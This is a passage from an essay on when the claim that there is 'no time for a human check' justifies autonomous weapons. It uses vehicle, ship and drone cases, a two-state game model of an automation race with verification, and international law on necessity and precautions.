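| Jammed attack drone | enemy jammer and drone designer | cable, earlier choice of target, aborting | shorter range, failed attacks | usually attacking wrongly |
| Machine-speed race | both sides | agreement, forces that survive a first strike | money, risk that the rival cheats | starting a war by mistake |

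In the car's case, there is no time for a human decision in the last half second, but that doesn't show whether 50 km/h was the right speed. A limit of 30 km/h would add 2.4 minutes to a 3 km drive without stops. Drivers would bear this delay, while pedestrians would get most of the benefit. The slower car would still need automatic braking for drivers who look away, so people can choose both the lower limit and automatic braking.

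The claim is strongest for the armoured vehicle, whose crew can gain time only if someone keeps attackers at a distance. Soldiers on foot could search the nearby buildings, but this would expose them to the same attackers without armour. An army could also keep its vehicles out of cities, unless it had to defend a city.

For the ship, the answer depends on where it is and what might be flying towards it. If the crew can't detect a fast missile until it is 5 km away, and the ship has to be there, automatic fire is necessary. If the navy could have sent a radar aircraft but preferred to save money, it is partly responsible for the shortage of time. Firing at the missile can still be justified, but because of that choice the navy should answer for any airliner the gun hits by mistake.

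The claim that there is no time for a human usually fails for the jammed drone, because the operator lacks a connection rather than time, and the designer decided what the drone would do without one. The claim is stronger when the drone is the only weapon that can reach a launcher about to fire at a city, since failing to attack may then be the worse error.

### When each side fears the other's speed

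A machine-speed race differs from the other cases because neither side alone can lengthen the time limit. A simple game shows when restraint could last. Suppose two rival states each choose whether to keep a human check on their attacks ("restrain") or remove it ("automate"). The invented numbers in the table rate how good each outcome is, first for state A and then for state B.

| | B restrains | B automates |
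|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A automates | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by making the same choice as B. If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by automating. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by restraining. The same is true for B, so mutual restraint and mutual automation are both stable, because neither state gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

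What A should do depends on what it expects from B. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is better for A when

*4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p)*

which means when *p* is more than one half. Two states that both prefer restraint can therefore still end up in a race because neither trusts the other enough. Reassurance may be all they need.

Now suppose a state that automates alone gets 5 instead of 3, because its speed lets it win quickly. Each state then does better by automating, whatever the other does, so both get 2 although both would prefer the 4 they would get if neither automated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise isn't enough to make restraint stable in a single round.

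A verified agreement can change the result. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating state with probability *q* before it gains any advantage, and the other state then automates as well. Cheating is worth 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* on average, which is less than the 4 from complying if *q* is more than one third. Inspectors can therefore miss more than half of all cheating and still deter it. But if automating alone is worth 10 instead of 5, they have to catch more than three quarters.

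The value of speed determines which of the two games is closer to reality. A state that automates alone gains little in attacks that take ten minutes, but may gain a lot in a close fight between machines. The risk of accidents also makes automation less attractive. Sauer describes a RAND war game in which players put their forces on full automatic to show resolve, and the machines used force in a situation nobody had anticipated. One war game isn't enough to estimate how likely this is, but leaders who take the danger seriously have less reason to automate first.

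Verification is difficult because, as Sauer points out, nobody can tell by looking at a weapon how much it depends on a human. Cold War inspectors could count missiles, but software is much easier to hide, and a state could update it after inspectors leave. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, suggest that states could tell each other which weapons they want to use with less human control than the normal rule requires, and why. This might create enough trust in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma states would need stronger evidence, such as records of human approval that inspectors could check.

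A state can also make restraint safer for itself, as nuclear states do with submarines. If being able to survive a sudden attack raises its payoff from 1 to 2.5 when only the rival automates, restraint becomes its best choice in the first game whatever the rival does, even without an agreement or trust.

The game is too simple in at least one important way, because it models only two states. If restraint benefits a state only when all ten of its rivals also show restraint, and each rival does so independently with a probability of 90%, the chance that all ten do is about 35%. Sauer expects the software to spread quickly, including to armed groups that would never sign an agreement. Restraint may therefore be easier to maintain for large, expensive weapons that few states can build than for cheap drones.

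### When a state creates its own emergency

Long before autonomous weapons existed, international lawyers were arguing about emergencies that leave no time to deliberate. In 1837, British forces entered American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship carrying recruits and supplies to Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that left "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

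The rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001 include a general plea of necessity. Under Article 25, a state can use this plea to excuse breaking an obligation only if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach also must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the state owes the obligation, or of the international community. The state can't use the plea if it had another lawful option, even a more expensive or less convenient one.

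Article 25 also bars the plea if the state contributed to the emergency. Hungary lost a case partly for this reason in 1997. It had abandoned work on dams on the Danube that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, arguing that the project threatened the environment. The International Court of Justice found that Hungary had helped bring about the situation. Only a substantial contribution bars the plea.

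Article 25 is stricter than the four questions, which leave room to reject an alternative because it costs too much. It also can't simply be applied to weapons, because a state can't use it to excuse breaking the rules on how to fight. Those rules were written for emergencies and already take military needs into account. But the principle behind Article 25 is still a good guide. Someone who helped create an emergency has a weaker claim to be excused for what they did in it.

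Military necessity is a different idea, from IHL. It allows armed forces to do what is necessary to defeat the enemy, provided the law doesn't forbid it. Some rules make an explicit exception for it. For example, an army may destroy enemy property if the needs of war urgently require it. The ban on attacking civilians has no such exception, so a state can't excuse an attack on civilians by saying that its weapon was too fast for anyone to check the target.

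### Does the duty to take precautions reach back to the design?

Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. "Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. If the only available weapon leaves no time for a human check, the commander can truthfully say that a check wasn't feasible, even though someone chose the design that ruled it out.

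On a narrow reading, the duty to take precautions begins when someone plans a particular attack, so it doesn't cover an engineer who worked on the weapon five years earlier. It would also be unfair to judge a commander by weapons that the army never bought. On a broader reading, a state can't make precautions impossible through its own purchases and then use that as an excuse for not taking them.

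The text clearly covers more than the last few seconds. A planner who can choose between a cable-controlled drone and one that selects its own target has to consider which is less likely to harm civilians. It is much less clear whether the duty covers the engineers. Article 36 of the same protocol does cover development, since it requires states to check whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. But a weapon can pass that review even if a slightly different design would have given its operator another ten seconds.

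Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that removing human judgment and supervision is compatible with the duty to take precautions, because unexpected changes on the battlefield can disrupt AI systems. They propose a treaty with separate rules on design. These would require weapons to present information in a form operators can understand, along with the reasons for suggesting a target. This would help operators use the time they have better. A treaty could also address the time limit itself by requiring states to record why they chose it and which slower designs they rejected.

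### Objections

The attacker is responsible for a missile attack, and the crew under attack can't fairly be blamed for defending itself. But the crew's government can still be partly responsible for how little time the crew has to respond. If it knew for years that an enemy had fast missiles and did nothing to detect them earlier, it can't treat the lack of time as a surprise. The necessity claim is sound if the government did everything it reasonably could and the missile appeared from behind a headland.

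An earlier choice should defeat the claim that there was no time only if it contributed substantially to the emergency, as Article 25 requires, and if there was a realistic alternative. Otherwise no one could ever say that they had run out of time, because every emergency can be traced back to somebody's choice. Nobody would have to brake for pedestrians if nobody had built cars. A lower speed limit is a realistic alternative, but abolishing cars is not. Some cases will be harder to judge, such as whether a navy could have stayed out of a strait that its country's trade depends on.

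Leaving time for a human can also lead to deaths. In the earlier example of a ship with three chances to intercept a missile, waiting 12 seconds for approval raised the risk of a hit from 2.7% to 9%. If a hit kills 30 sailors on average, the wait adds about 1.9 deaths per attack. Requiring approval would then save lives overall only if it stopped the ship from mistakenly shooting down more than one airliner carrying 200 people in every 106 or so attacks. It might do so near a busy airport, but probably not far out at sea, where there are few airliners. Waiting for approval therefore isn't automatically the more humane choice, although comparing deaths doesn't settle the question, because the sailors accepted a risk that the passengers did not.

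The strongest objection is that a choice is hardly free if refusing would be ruinous. A country under invasion, whose enemy jams every radio link, may have to let its drones choose targets or lose the war. Treating that country like a state that automates for convenience would be unfair. The law of state responsibility makes a similar allowance for a state coerced by another, but only if the coercion left it no effective choice, not if it just made refusing harder.

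This objection can excuse the country under invasion, but an ally that could have supplied cable-controlled drones, or a larger power that started the race, may have had plenty of choice. The excuse can also expire. If longer cables become available or the enemy agrees to a limit, keeping a human in charge of targeting may no longer be ruinous.
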